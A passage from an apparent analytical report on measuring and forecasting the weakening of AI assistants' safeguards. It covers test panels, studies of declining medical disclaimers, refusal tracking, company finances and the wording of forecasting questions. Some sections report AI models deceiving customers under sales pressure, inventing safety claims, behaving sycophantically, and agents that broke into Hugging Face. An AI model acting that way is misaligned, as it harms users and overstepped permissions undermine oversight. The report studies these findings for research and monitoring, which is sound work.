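Some questions should stay secret, because a company could train its model to do well on published ones, deliberately or by accident. If the assistant still gives warnings on the public questions but has stopped giving them on the secret ones, the public results are misleading. The testers can publish a digital fingerprint of the secret questions at the start, so outsiders can later confirm that nobody changed them. Every run sends the questions to the company, so they are never completely secret. Testers can reduce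 this exposure by holding some questions in reserve and using them only once a year.

### The app and the programming interface

Researchers usually test models through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send questions to a model directly. This is quick and cheap, but most people use an app or website, where the company adds its own instructions, filters and other features.

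Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, put the same questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through their APIs and their chatbot apps. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and repeated answers were more consistent. The largest gap was on a test of sycophancy, where Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points worse in the app. Adding publicly circulated copies of the apps' hidden instructions to the API requests did not close the accuracy gap. The researchers couldn't confirm that each app and API used the same model, so some of the difference may come from the models themselves.

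The gap between app and API results doesn't always run in the same direction. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) found more sycophancy in the app for three of four models, but on one measure DeepSeek's rate was 82.3% through the API and 43.0% in the app. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) simulated long conversations with users who showed signs of delusional or conspiratorial thinking. GPT-4o referred these users to outside help 40 times as often in the app as through the API. Testers therefore can't correct API results by a fixed amount.

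The API and website versions can also change independently. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) found that in November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast endorsed a pseudo-scientific claim to about the same degree through the API and on the website, with average scores of 74.8 and 71.7. In a later round, the API score was still about 75, but most of the website's answers scored zero. A panel that used only the API would have missed this improvement, and could also miss a weakening.

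The best compromise is probably to run the full panel through the API and a smaller part of it in the app, and report the two separately. To make the comparison fair, Wang and colleagues turned off memory and, where they could, web search. They asked each question in a new chat, sent it to all versions within seconds of each other, and repeated it five times. They also asked at most 150 questions every three hours. At that rate, collecting 1,000 answers takes about 20 hours. Companies' terms of service may prohibit automated testing of their apps, so some testers will have to type the questions by hand.

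A similar comparison could test OpenAI's promise that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Testers could ask ChatGPT the same shopping questions from Free accounts that see ads and Free accounts that have opted out of them, then check whether it recommends advertised products more often to the accounts with ads. If they compared Free with Plus accounts instead, any difference might only be due to the two plans using different models.

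### Storing and scoring the answers

Testers should save the full text of every answer, along with the date, the settings, the type of account and the model name that the company reports. The name alone isn't enough to identify the version tested. Flathers and colleagues tested 41 models but could select a dated version of only five, and developers could update some of the others without notice. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for GPT-5 with another benchmark's results from that August for the same API model name. The August results showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good, and the October results showed the reverse.

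Testers should write down the scoring rule before anyone sees the answers. Software can do most of the scoring if people check a sample. Flathers and colleagues used a language model to score answers and had eight people check 300 of them, two per answer. They used 100 of these answers to improve the instructions for human scorers and the other 200 for a single final test.

Even people disagree on seemingly simple questions. The two human scorers agreed 93% of the time on whether an answer included a statement that the model was not a doctor or not qualified to advise, but only 77% of the time on whether it included advice to see a professional. The people found such advice in 74% of the answers and the software found it in 85%. If a panel switched from human scorers to that software between two versions, the safeguard would appear 11 points stronger even if the assistant hadn't changed.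 Anyone who changes the scoring method should also rescore the old answers, which is possible only if they kept the full text.

### How many answers a panel needs

Suppose an assistant gives a warning in 20% of its answers, and five updates each reduce that share by two percentage points. Testers commonly aim for 80% power at the 5% level. This means that they will detect a real change of a given size four times out of five, and will report a change that didn't happen one time in twenty. If the share of answers with a warning is *p*₁ in one version and *p*₂ in another, the number of answers they need from each version is roughly

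*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, the standard values for a 5% significance level and 80% power. For the first step, from 20% to 18%, *n* is 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1476) / 0.0004, or about 6,000. For the whole fall from 20% to 10%, it is 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.09) / 0.01, or about 200.

| Share of answers with a warning | Answers per version to detect the latest step | Answers per version to detect the fall since launch |
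|---|---|---|
| 18% after the first update | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| 16% after the second | 5,500 | 1,400 |
| 14% after the third | 5,000 | 600 |
| 12% after the fourth | 4,400 | 330 |
| 10% after the fifth | 3,800 | 200 |

With 200 answers per version, testers have less than a 10% chance of detecting any particular step, but about an 80% chance of detecting the total change since launch. They can test for the total change only if they kept the answers from launch.

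The formula treats each answer as independent, so 200 different questions provide more information than 20 questions asked ten times each. Testers can sometimes use fewer questions if they compare the two versions' answers question by question. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), which compared ChatGPT's app with its API, used the same target power and significance level and set a minimum of 197 questions.

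Testers who check 50 topics at the 5% significance level will get two or three false alarms per run on average, even if nothing has changed. They should choose one or two main measures in advance and treat a jump in any other topic as a reason to run more tests.

### The decline in medical disclaimers

In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 in a similar way. They used 500 medical questions based on common web searches, with 100 each on symptoms, emergencies, medication, mental health and test results, and 1,500 images, with 500 each of mammograms, chest X-rays and skin. They gave each question or image three times to every model tested on it.

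Disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers to the medical questions for 2022, 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. Sharma and colleagues report that the rate for images fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure for images is hard to reconcile with their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of four models from 2025, gave disclaimers for 68.8% of chest X-rays and over a quarter of the other images, which would bring that year's average to about 10%. The results for questions are more consistent.

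The yearly averages have weaknesses too. The 2022 average comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI may have changed before the researchers tested it in early 2025. The 2024 average depends heavily on Gemini 1.5 Flash, which gave disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers, while the other models from that year averaged about 1%. Comparing models from the same company avoids some of these problems.

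| Company | Earlier model | 2025 model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4, 16.5% | GPT-4.5, 0% |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash, 57.2% | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus, 7.3% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1.8% |
| xAI | Grok Beta, 6% | Grok 3, 0% |

Disclaimers became rarer at all four companies, so the decline is probably real even without the 2022 figure.

Whether users lost much protection is less clear. Sharma and colleagues counted a disclaimer only if the answer made clear that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice, so advice to see a doctor did not count. Disclaimers also became rarer as models became more accurate, with a correlation of −0.64 between the two across the image tests. Part of the decline may therefore be a correction. But newer models were both more accurate and less likely to give disclaimers, so the correlation doesn't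 show that one caused the other. Sharma and colleagues argue that even an accurate model can't replace a professional, and that its fluent answers may lead people to trust it too much.

The study shows that disclaimers declined, but not that commercial pressure caused the decline. Companies may have dropped disclaimers to keep users, but they may also have trained models to give shorter answers, or decided that advice to see a doctor was more useful than a disclaimer. Sharma and colleagues could not see the companies' design decisions and don't attribute the decline to any particular one. Ads in ChatGPT can't be the direct cause, because they began about a year after the tests. Better evidence of a commercial motive would be an internal experiment in which removing disclaimers retained more users, followed by a decision to remove them.

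### Advice to see a doctor

*Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis et al., 2026), published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, counted referrals as well as disclaimers. In July 2025, the researchers put 227 questions from real patients to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3. They rated the 908 answers on a five-point scale, from no disclaimer or referral to urgent advice to get medical help.

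About 97% of the answers advised consulting a professional, at least if symptoms continued or got worse. Grok 3 gave no disclaimers in the earlier study, but here 89% of its answers plainly or urgently advised seeing a professional. The models also gave stronger advice in more urgent cases. Only four of the 160 answers to the most urgent questions fell short of a plain referral.

These figures may be higher than in everyday use, because Reis and colleagues kept only questions from people with undiagnosed symptoms who had not yet seen anyone about them. GPT-4o did most of the scoring, and its agreement with two doctors who checked a sample ranged from moderate to substantial. All the answers came from one day, so the study can't show whether referrals were becoming more or less common.

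The two studies are compatible. By 2025, models had mostly stopped stating that they weren't doctors, but they still told most people with new symptoms to see one. However, a referral replaces only part of a disclaimer, because someone who reads "see a doctor if this continues" knows what to do next but not how far to trust the rest of the answer.

Flathers and colleagues tested newer models in 2026, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Of the models' 35,055 answers about mental health, 11% contained a disclaimer and 85% advised seeing a professional. Disclaimer rates varied widely between models. Of the 41 models, 21 gave disclaimers in fewer than 2% of their answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus gave them in 91%.

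Flathers and colleagues found no clear pattern in the use of disclaimers across model generations. Disclaimers became rarer in some product lines. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave one in 31% of its answers to patients, and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 1%. Claude models rarely gave disclaimers in any generation tested. Grok 3 gave none, but Grok 4.3 gave them in more than half of its answers to patients and relatives, so their absence in one xAI model did not mean that later ones would lack them too.

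Results from different studies can't be combined into one trend. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave disclaimers in 80.7% of its mental-health answers in the study by Sharma and colleagues, but in only 12% of its answers to patients in this one. The questions and scoring methods differed, which probably explains much of the gap.

### Tracking refusals with AI Watchman

AI Watchman comes closer to a true fixed panel because it repeatedly tests models on the same material. Dai, Lurie and colleagues built it from fixed versions of 3,121 Wikipedia articles on social issues, as described in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025). Every two weeks it prompts GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's model to repeat the text of each article, then publishes the share they refuse. Because the articles are mostly harmless, a fall in refusals would usually mean that a model had become less overcautious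 rather than that its safeguards had weakened.

GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the requests and GPT-5 only 1.2%, which matches OpenAI's statement that GPT-5 refuses less. But GPT-4.1 cited the length of the text in about 70% of its refusals, compared with 5% for GPT-5. Excluding those refusals, both models refused a little over 1% of the requests. Dai and colleagues doubt that length was always the real reason, since GPT-4.1 repeated hundreds of longer articles. In any case, the overall refusal rates don't show that OpenAI relaxed its rules on sensitive subjects.

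The system also detected changes that OpenAI had not announced. Between August 18 and September 1, 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for articles on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing two articles on abortion, and GPT-4.1 soon refused more of them too. Dai and colleagues found no evidence that a bill on abortion medication, which Texas legislators were passing at the time, caused the change.

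To check whether the change was real, the researchers ran some requests 100 times each on GPT-4.1. The model explicitly refused the article on abortion 88 times and avoided repeating it in the other 12, but it never refused an unrelated article on skilled workers. It refused an article on anti-abortion movements 75 times, although it had not refused it in the regular runs. If a model refuses a request 75% of the time, two single runs will give different results more than a third of the time, even if the model hasn't changed. Repeating the request is therefore the best first response to a surprising result.

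Refusals were also hard to count. AI Watchman finds most of them by searching for phrases such as "I can't repeat", and Dai and colleagues had to write an almost entirely new list of phrases for GPT-5. Models also avoided some requests without openly refusing, by summarising the article or leaving parts out. At least once, DeepSeek replaced a passage on Taiwan with the Chinese government's position. AI Watchman doesn't count these answers as refusals, so its refusal rate can fall just because a model starts refusing less openly.

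Dai and colleagues estimate that a year of weekly test runs would cost between $11,180 and $14,300 in API fees, and that repeating every request to measure variation could raise this a hundredfold. Testers can avoid most of that expense by using shorter texts and repeating only the requests whose results have changed.

### How models respond to sales pressure

The studies so far didn't vary commercial pressure, so they can't show how it affects an assistant's answers. Petrova and Burden (2026) varied it in *The Missing Red Line*, giving eight models the role of a company's assistant in 32 situations, such as selling supplements to people with medical conditions or investments to people they might not suit. The products that earned the company the most were the most likely to harm the customer.

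Each situation had five levels of pressure in the system prompt. The model was a neutral assistant at the lowest level, and at the highest it was instructed that only revenue mattered and that it should leave out any caveat that might make a customer hesitate. One AI model played the customer and another scored each conversation from 1 to 10. Petrova and Burden called a score of 7 or more a catastrophic failure, meaning the assistant had actively harmed or deceived the customer.

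| Model | Catastrophic failures at the highest pressure |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17% |
| Mistral Large | 26% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 27% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 29% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32% |
| Grok 4.1 | 41% |

With neutral instructions, the models' average score was 1.08, close to the safest possible. Under pressure, some models invented safety claims or discouraged customers from seeing a doctor. No model became significantly more careful when the possible harm was greater, and five became less careful.

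Claude Opus 4.5 was the judge and the best performer, so its scores may have been biased. However, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro rated Claude models higher by similar margins when they scored related conversations, and people who scored 100 conversations largely agreed with Claude's scores. A bigger limitation is that the conversations were simulated, and few real companies would write instructions as blunt as those at the highest level.

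The experiment measures how susceptible each model was at one moment, not whether any model had changed. Grok 4.1's 41% could be better or worse than the results of earlier Grok models. The pressure also came from a hypothetical business using the model, so the results don't show that the developers had weakened their own safeguards to make money.

Petrova and Burden published their scenarios and scripts, so others could repeat the experiment on each new version of a model with the same simulated customer and judge. If a model's failure rate then rose from 2% to 10% at the same level of pressure, its safeguards would have weakened. Even a single measurement is useful to a forecaster. A company can change an assistant's instructions overnight without training a new model, so a high failure rate means that the assistant's safeguards could weaken with very little warning.

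## Revenue, staffing and testing time as early signs

A prompt panel can detect a weakened assistant only after the company has changed it. For earlier warning, forecasters can look at where the company's money comes from, who has left, and how long it tests new models. Such a sign is useful only if it tends to appear early enough before a weakening to leave time to act, and appears less often when no weakening follows. Nobody seems to have counted these signs across many companies, so the evidence comes from a few well-known cases.

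### Revenue, spending commitments and stock listings

Dependence on advertising is more useful for predicting which safeguards are at risk than when they will weaken. Google earned most of its money from ads throughout the 13 years in which it changed its ad labels eight times, so its dependence on ads didn't indicate when the next change would come. A new source of revenue is a better sign of timing. OpenAI, for instance, loosened its rule on ads near medical and legal advice within weeks of reaching $100 million in annualized ad revenue.

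Losses are a weak sign, because Facebook and Google weakened safeguards while they were very profitable. Spending commitments may be a better measure of pressure, since a company that has promised to spend far more than it earns has to keep growing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reviews the document Anthropic filed in October before selling shares to the public. He puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, its cash at $131 billion and its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal about 12 years of revenue. Revenue had grown by about 45% in three months, a slower rate than before.

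Anthropic's ownership may reduce this pressure. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake can generally choose most of the board, and the founders control 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. Outside investors therefore can't easily force Anthropic to drop a safeguard, but the founders could still choose to drop one. Mark Zuckerberg also kept majority control when Facebook listed its shares in May 2012. Six months later, the company proposed ending its users' right to vote, citing its publicly traded shares as one reason.

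The date a company goes public is, by itself, a poor guide to when its safeguards will weaken. Anthropic loosened its promise to pause in February 2026, eight months before it filed to go public, so anyone who waited for the filing would have missed that change.

Filings also leave a lot out. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) criticises the company for saying little about the risks to everyone else. A weakening that harmed the public but not Anthropic might never appear in a filing. Statements of intent can also go out of date quickly. Mowshowitz reads the filing as indicating that Anthropic would not slow its development unless the whole industry did. A month later, Anthropic announced that it had unilaterally delayed its next model.

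### Safety staff who leave

David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in early October 2026. In an essay for The Atlantic, he called the company's culture broken and wrote that its trial-and-error approach "guarantees periodic failures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear plants and busy airports, where backup systems catch human mistakes.

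OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, and some evidence supported this. The company had recently stopped training its most advanced models and held back a new one over problems found in testing. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) describes that model as cancelled, while Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) describes it as delayed. One pause doesn't answer Robinson's criticism of how the company works in general. But someone who predicted looser safeguards from his resignation would have missed that OpenAI had just become more cautious.

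Other departures provide equally mixed evidence. Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI dissolved the team that month.

| Who left | When | What the company did next | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yonatan Zunger, Google | 2016 | Limited recommendations of borderline YouTube videos in January 2019 | Stronger |
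| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | Loosened parts of its safety framework 11 months later | Weaker |
| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI | February 2026 | Allowed ads near more conversations two months later | Weaker |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | Announced a delay to its next model in November | Stronger |
| David Robinson, OpenAI | October 2026 | Clarified its ad policy in November | Unchanged |

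Two of the five departures came before a weakening and two before a strengthening. These are famous cases, so the proportions mean little. The 11 months after Leike left are also long enough that OpenAI might well have loosened something even if he had stayed.

Departures are weak evidence mainly because they are so common. Suppose a company has 100 safety staff and 15% of them leave each year. If they leave at random times, the chance that at least one leaves in any three-month period is 1 − e^(−3.75), or about 98%. A recent departure will therefore precede almost every quarter, whether or not safeguards weaken in it. If the team doubles, departures will double too, even if nobody is any unhappier. Forecasters should therefore track the share of staff who leave, and give more weight to departures of people who approve launches or write the safety reports. At a young company, a few departures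 can also remove a lot of experience. After three and a half years, Robinson was "among the longest-tenured employees" at OpenAI.

People who leave and speak out are also self-selected, since someone who thinks the company is careful has little reason to resign in protest. Companies also influence the record. Bot Mutiny cites reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, though TechCrunch reported no connection with Robinson's resignation. Whatever the reason for such dismissals, they may discourage other employees from talking.

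In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 current employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Their statement describes the whole industry, so it can't show which company will weaken a safeguard or when.

### Shorter testing before release

The Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that some testers now had only days to examine OpenAI's new models. Testers of GPT-4 had six months before its release in 2023, and one said they found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient, and its head of safety systems said the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness.

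If a shorter test checks less, it already weakens safeguards, and it may also be a sign of other weakening. The report appeared on April 11, 2025, four days before OpenAI published its revised safety framework and two weeks before it finished releasing the flattering GPT-4o update. That is very little warning, and more time might not have prevented the GPT-4o problem, since OpenAI wasn't testing for sycophancy.

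Testing time is easy to misreport, even without lying. Automated tests may do in an hour what once took people a week, and a company can count from the day it first tests an early version of the model. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI often ran safety tests on earlier versions instead of the final one, and that the company defended this by saying the versions were basically identical. A more useful figure would be the number of days outside testers had with the released version.

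### Meta's automated risk reviews

Meta planned to have AI carry out up to 90% of the risk reviews for changes to its products, according to internal documents that NPR described in May 2025. People had done most of this work, which includes checking for threats to privacy and to children. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep using human experts for new and complex issues.

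Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025), in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, argue that a system trained on Meta's past decisions would repeat the company's tolerance for risk. This would be an automated version of NASA's shifting standard. They also note that replacing reviewers removes people who might object or become whistleblowers. Their claim that AI can't identify new risks at all is too strong for current models.

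Human review had not prevented serious failures at Meta either. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji describe an internal policy that allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it. Because people approved the policy, it isn't evidence that automation weakens safeguards.

They see the automation as part of a longer trend in which Meta dissolved its Responsible AI unit in 2023 and later stopped using outside fact-checkers. But Meta announced the end of US fact-checking in January 2025, more than a year after closing the unit. The change in American politics that winter is a more likely cause than the loss of the team.

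Automation also affects safety work at AI companies. In its filing, Anthropic warned investors that its models increasingly perform its research, "including our safety research", and that misbehaving models could undermine that work. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a further warning that the company's ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline". These warnings are a reason to ask which checks still need a person's approval, but they don't prove that Anthropic's reviews have got worse, because companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

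### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Several financial signs had suggested that it would hurry instead. It had listed its shares on November 19, its growth had slowed, and its share price had briefly fallen below its initial offering price of $83, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*.

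Amodei wrote that the company wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment, or how reliably it acts as intended. No incident had prompted the decision, and Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

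Estimates of how much the delay matters differ widely. Anthropic's chief executive calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Lifland estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low (2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

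Lifland expects more from another of Anthropic's measures, a trial in which the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help improve later ones. He estimates that continuing this throughout a period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

Amodei and Lifland could both be right, because Amodei is describing what Anthropic gives up relative to its rivals, while Lifland is describing how much time everyone else gains. Amodei's measure is more useful for predicting whether a company will put money before its safeguards, but he has an obvious interest in making the sacrifice sound large.

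Some outsiders doubted that the pause was a sacrifice. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of training and would have spent the six weeks on later stages anyway. Another replied that moving so many researchers to safety work was itself a sacrifice. The independent evaluators now working inside Anthropic may be able to settle this, if the company lets them publish what they find.

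The delay may also have been easier to afford after the listing, which raised $81 billion. In September, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) had complained that Amodei was worried about AI but not worried enough to postpone the sale of shares. The shares rose 15.9% on the day the delay was announced, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Investors may have welcomed the delay, but they may also have been reacting to rumours that weekend that Anthropic had found new ways to defeat encryption.

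The pause on releases counts as a strengthening of safeguards, and Anthropic seems to have gone further than its written policy required. A forecaster who had tracked only the weakened wording of that policy would have expected less caution. However, because the pause is voluntary, Anthropic can end it at any time without breaking a promise.

OpenAI had also paused training for two weeks that summer after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Kahn, 2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing".

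### Ranking the signs

The table lists the signs from most to least useful. The order is a judgement based on very few cases, and each sign is too weak to support a forecast on its own.

| Sign | Availability | Lead time | Ease of manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New revenue sources and spending commitments | Good for listed companies, which report every quarter | Weeks for OpenAI's ads, otherwise unclear | Hard, because misleading investors is illegal |
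| Closure of a safety team | Fairly good, since staff or reporters usually reveal it | About 11 months at OpenAI, over a year at Meta | Moderate, because a company can rename a team or scatter its members |
| Shorter testing | Poor, mostly from leaks | Four days to two weeks in one case | Easy, because the company decides when testing starts |
| Automated risk review | Poor, mostly from leaks | Unknown | Easy, because the company decides which changes are low-risk |
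| Individual departures | Good if the person speaks publicly | Two to 11 months, often with no weakening | Moderate, because a company can discourage criticism |
| Stock market listing | Very good | Six months at Facebook, but Anthropic announced a strengthening after 11 days | Hard to hide, though the company chooses the date |

To find out how often these signs are false alarms, forecasters need to record them before they know the outcome. At the end of each quarter, they could note which signs had appeared at each company, including companies where nothing seemed wrong, and check a year later which safeguards had changed.

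## Turning the evidence into a forecast

Signs of pressure help a forecaster only if they change the probability of a particular event. Estimating that probability requires a question that someone can later settle, a fair set of past cases, some arithmetic and an adjustment for current signs. OpenAI's advertising rules are a convenient example because the company lists revisions to them by month.

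### Writing a question that can be settled

Zoë Hitzig's warning raises an obvious question, whether OpenAI will go back on its advertising principles, but two people could read the same policy next June and answer it differently. *Question writing and submission guidelines*, from the public forecasting site Metaculus, recommends a test named after the forecasting researcher Phil Tetlock. A question passes if a genuine clairvoyant could tell you definitively whether the event happened. This one fails because it doesn't define "go back on".

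A better version names a document, a starting point and a deadline:

> Between December 6, 2026 and June 5, 2027, will OpenAI publish a version of its *Ad policies* that allows ads in a kind of conversation, or from a kind of advertiser, that version 1.7 excluded?

It also needs rules for unclear cases:

- Saved copies of the policy settle the question, because OpenAI's changelog might leave something out.
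- A change counts even if OpenAI limits it to one country, doesn't announce it or later reverses it. A plan to make a change doesn't count.
- A revision that loosens one exclusion and tightens another counts, with a flag.
- If version 1.7 doesn't clearly exclude something, allowing it doesn't count.
- If OpenAI moves the rules to another public document, that document takes over. If it withdraws them without a replacement, the answer is yes.
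- Two people who haven't seen the forecasts judge the result separately, and a third, named in advance, settles any disagreement.

These rules still leave a gap. In version 1.7, OpenAI prohibits ads for financial services outside the US "unless approved by OpenAI". It could therefore approve a British bank's ads without changing the policy, and the answer would still be no. A forecaster who cares about what users see needs a second question about the ads themselves.

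Several of these rules resemble those that Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, used for a question about ads in ChatGPT. Accrue's *GPT ads by...?* reproduces Polymarket's rules. A release limited to one region or group of users counted, but a closed test or an announcement did not. Ads that OpenAI later removed still counted. OpenAI announced its ads on January 16, 2026, but did not begin showing them until February 9, to some users in one country. The version of the question with a January 31 deadline therefore settled as no, according to the market-data site Struct.

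A question can also fail because the company drops the rule it depends on. On Manifold, a site where people bet play money, someone asked whether the security commitments Anthropic had made by October 2023 would lead it to stop scaling up its models for a month or more. When a commenter asked what would happen if Anthropic replaced the commitments, the question's author replied that the question would settle as no unless the new ones were strictly stronger. So the answer would be the same whether Anthropic kept its commitments and never needed to pause, or abandoned them. It would be better to ask separately whether the commitments survive and whether they cause a pause.

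A single verb can also make a forecasting question hard to settle. Anthropic's policy once sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and in 2025 the company activated its Level 3 protections when it launched Claude Opus 4. On Manifold's question *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3*, one user proposed a yes resolution, but another objected that Anthropic had specifically not claimed that the model was at Level 3. Using "activate" instead of "announce" would have avoided the argument. Questions about percentages can be ambiguous too. FutureSearch, which published a forecast of advertising's share of OpenAI's revenue in 2028, warns that the answer could depend on whether OpenAI reports ChatGPT's revenue separately.

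Somebody will still have to make judgement calls. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* points out that prediction markets settle thousands of questions a month, so at least one is likely to depend on an odd case nobody foresaw. The betting site Kalshi leaves such cases to a staff member.

Questions about behaviour need to be just as precise. "Will ChatGPT become less cautious about health?" could become "Will the share of ChatGPT's answers that advise seeing a professional be at least ten percentage points lower in June 2027 than in December 2026, measured on the same named set of prompts with a fixed scoring rule?"

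### Choosing cases before knowing what happened

Facebook, Google and YouTube are poor sources for a base rate because people remember them for having changed. Suppose someone follows 30 products for five years. Three become famous for weakening their safeguards ten times each, and the other 27 weaken theirs once each. The true rate is 57 weakenings in 150 product-years, or 0.38 per product per year. Someone who studies only the famous three will find 30 weakenings in 15 product-years, or two per product per year, which is more than five times the true rate.

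Anthropic made this kind of argument when it pledged to keep ads out of Claude, writing that "advertising incentives, once introduced, tend to expand over time" (quoted in Sherwood News). That may be true, but Anthropic sells an ad-free rival to ChatGPT, and the quoted passage includes no count of products whose ads stayed limited.

To avoid a biased sample, a forecaster should choose cases by a rule unrelated to the outcome. For example, they could take the 20 most-used assistants on January 1, 2027, including those nobody has complained about, and follow them all until a fixed date. Assistants whose companies close or stop publishing their policies should stay in the sample, with a note of when the record ended.

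Zhu came close to this by collecting the safety frameworks of all twelve developers that published one after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, regardless of how the documents later changed. Five of the twelve had only one labelled version, so the analysis of changes excluded them. Excluding them makes sense in a study of revisions, but a forecaster estimating a yearly rate has to include the years in which those five companies revised nothing.

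For older cases, Zhu cites a dataset of more than a million privacy policies that Amos and colleagues collected from the Internet Archive. A forecaster could choose 100 companies from it at random before reading any of their histories.

The starting date can also bias a rate. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022), a guide to estimating base rates, explains that if the period under study begins with the first known event, that event shouldn't count, because a period chosen that way is bound to contain it. The period for ChatGPT's ad policy starts with version 1.0 rather than with a weakening, so both of its clear weakenings count. Some bias remains, since the policy attracted attention partly because people expected it to loosen.

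### How far platforms resemble AI assistants

A fair sample of social networks and search engines could still mislead, because assistants differ from them in at least five ways.

Subscriptions give AI companies a source of income besides ads, and OpenAI keeps ads out of most of its paid plans. A company with many paying customers has less need to loosen its ad rules than Facebook had. But subscribers can cancel if an assistant refuses too many requests, so relying on subscriptions may increase the pressure on companies to make their assistants refuse less.

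Conversations with an assistant are also private. Li and colleagues note that many people can inspect a public post, while a tailored exchange may be visible mainly to the user and the provider. Outsiders will therefore miss more cases of weakened safeguards, and public anger of the kind that made Google remove its icons is less likely to build. AI companies will probably reverse changes to their assistants' answers less often than the platforms reversed theirs.

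The chance that an assistant's behavioural safeguards will weaken is better estimated per model release than per year. A new model can change how an assistant answers thousands of kinds of question at once, including some that nobody meant to change, as happened with GPT-4o. Google's ad labels, by contrast, changed only when someone redesigned them.

Liability probably pushes the other way. US law has long protected platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. It is less clear that this protection covers what a company's own model writes, and the Raine family's lawsuit shows how serious such claims can be. Fear of lawsuits may lead companies to strengthen safeguards on self-harm and medical advice, or to use their terms of service to shift responsibility onto users. It gives them little reason to keep ads for harmless products out of most conversations.

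Policies for AI assistants also change faster than platforms' policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July as version 3.4, less than three years after version 1.0. OpenAI revised its ad policy seven times in about eight months, while Google took more than 13 years to make eight changes to its ad labels. Two of OpenAI's seven revisions clearly weakened its policy, compared with three of Google's eight. These shares are close, even though OpenAI's clear weakenings came more than ten times as often. The samples are tiny, and OpenAI's policy covers much more than labels, but the comparison suggests that a rate per revision carries over from platforms to assistants better than a rate per year.

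### Calculating the base rate

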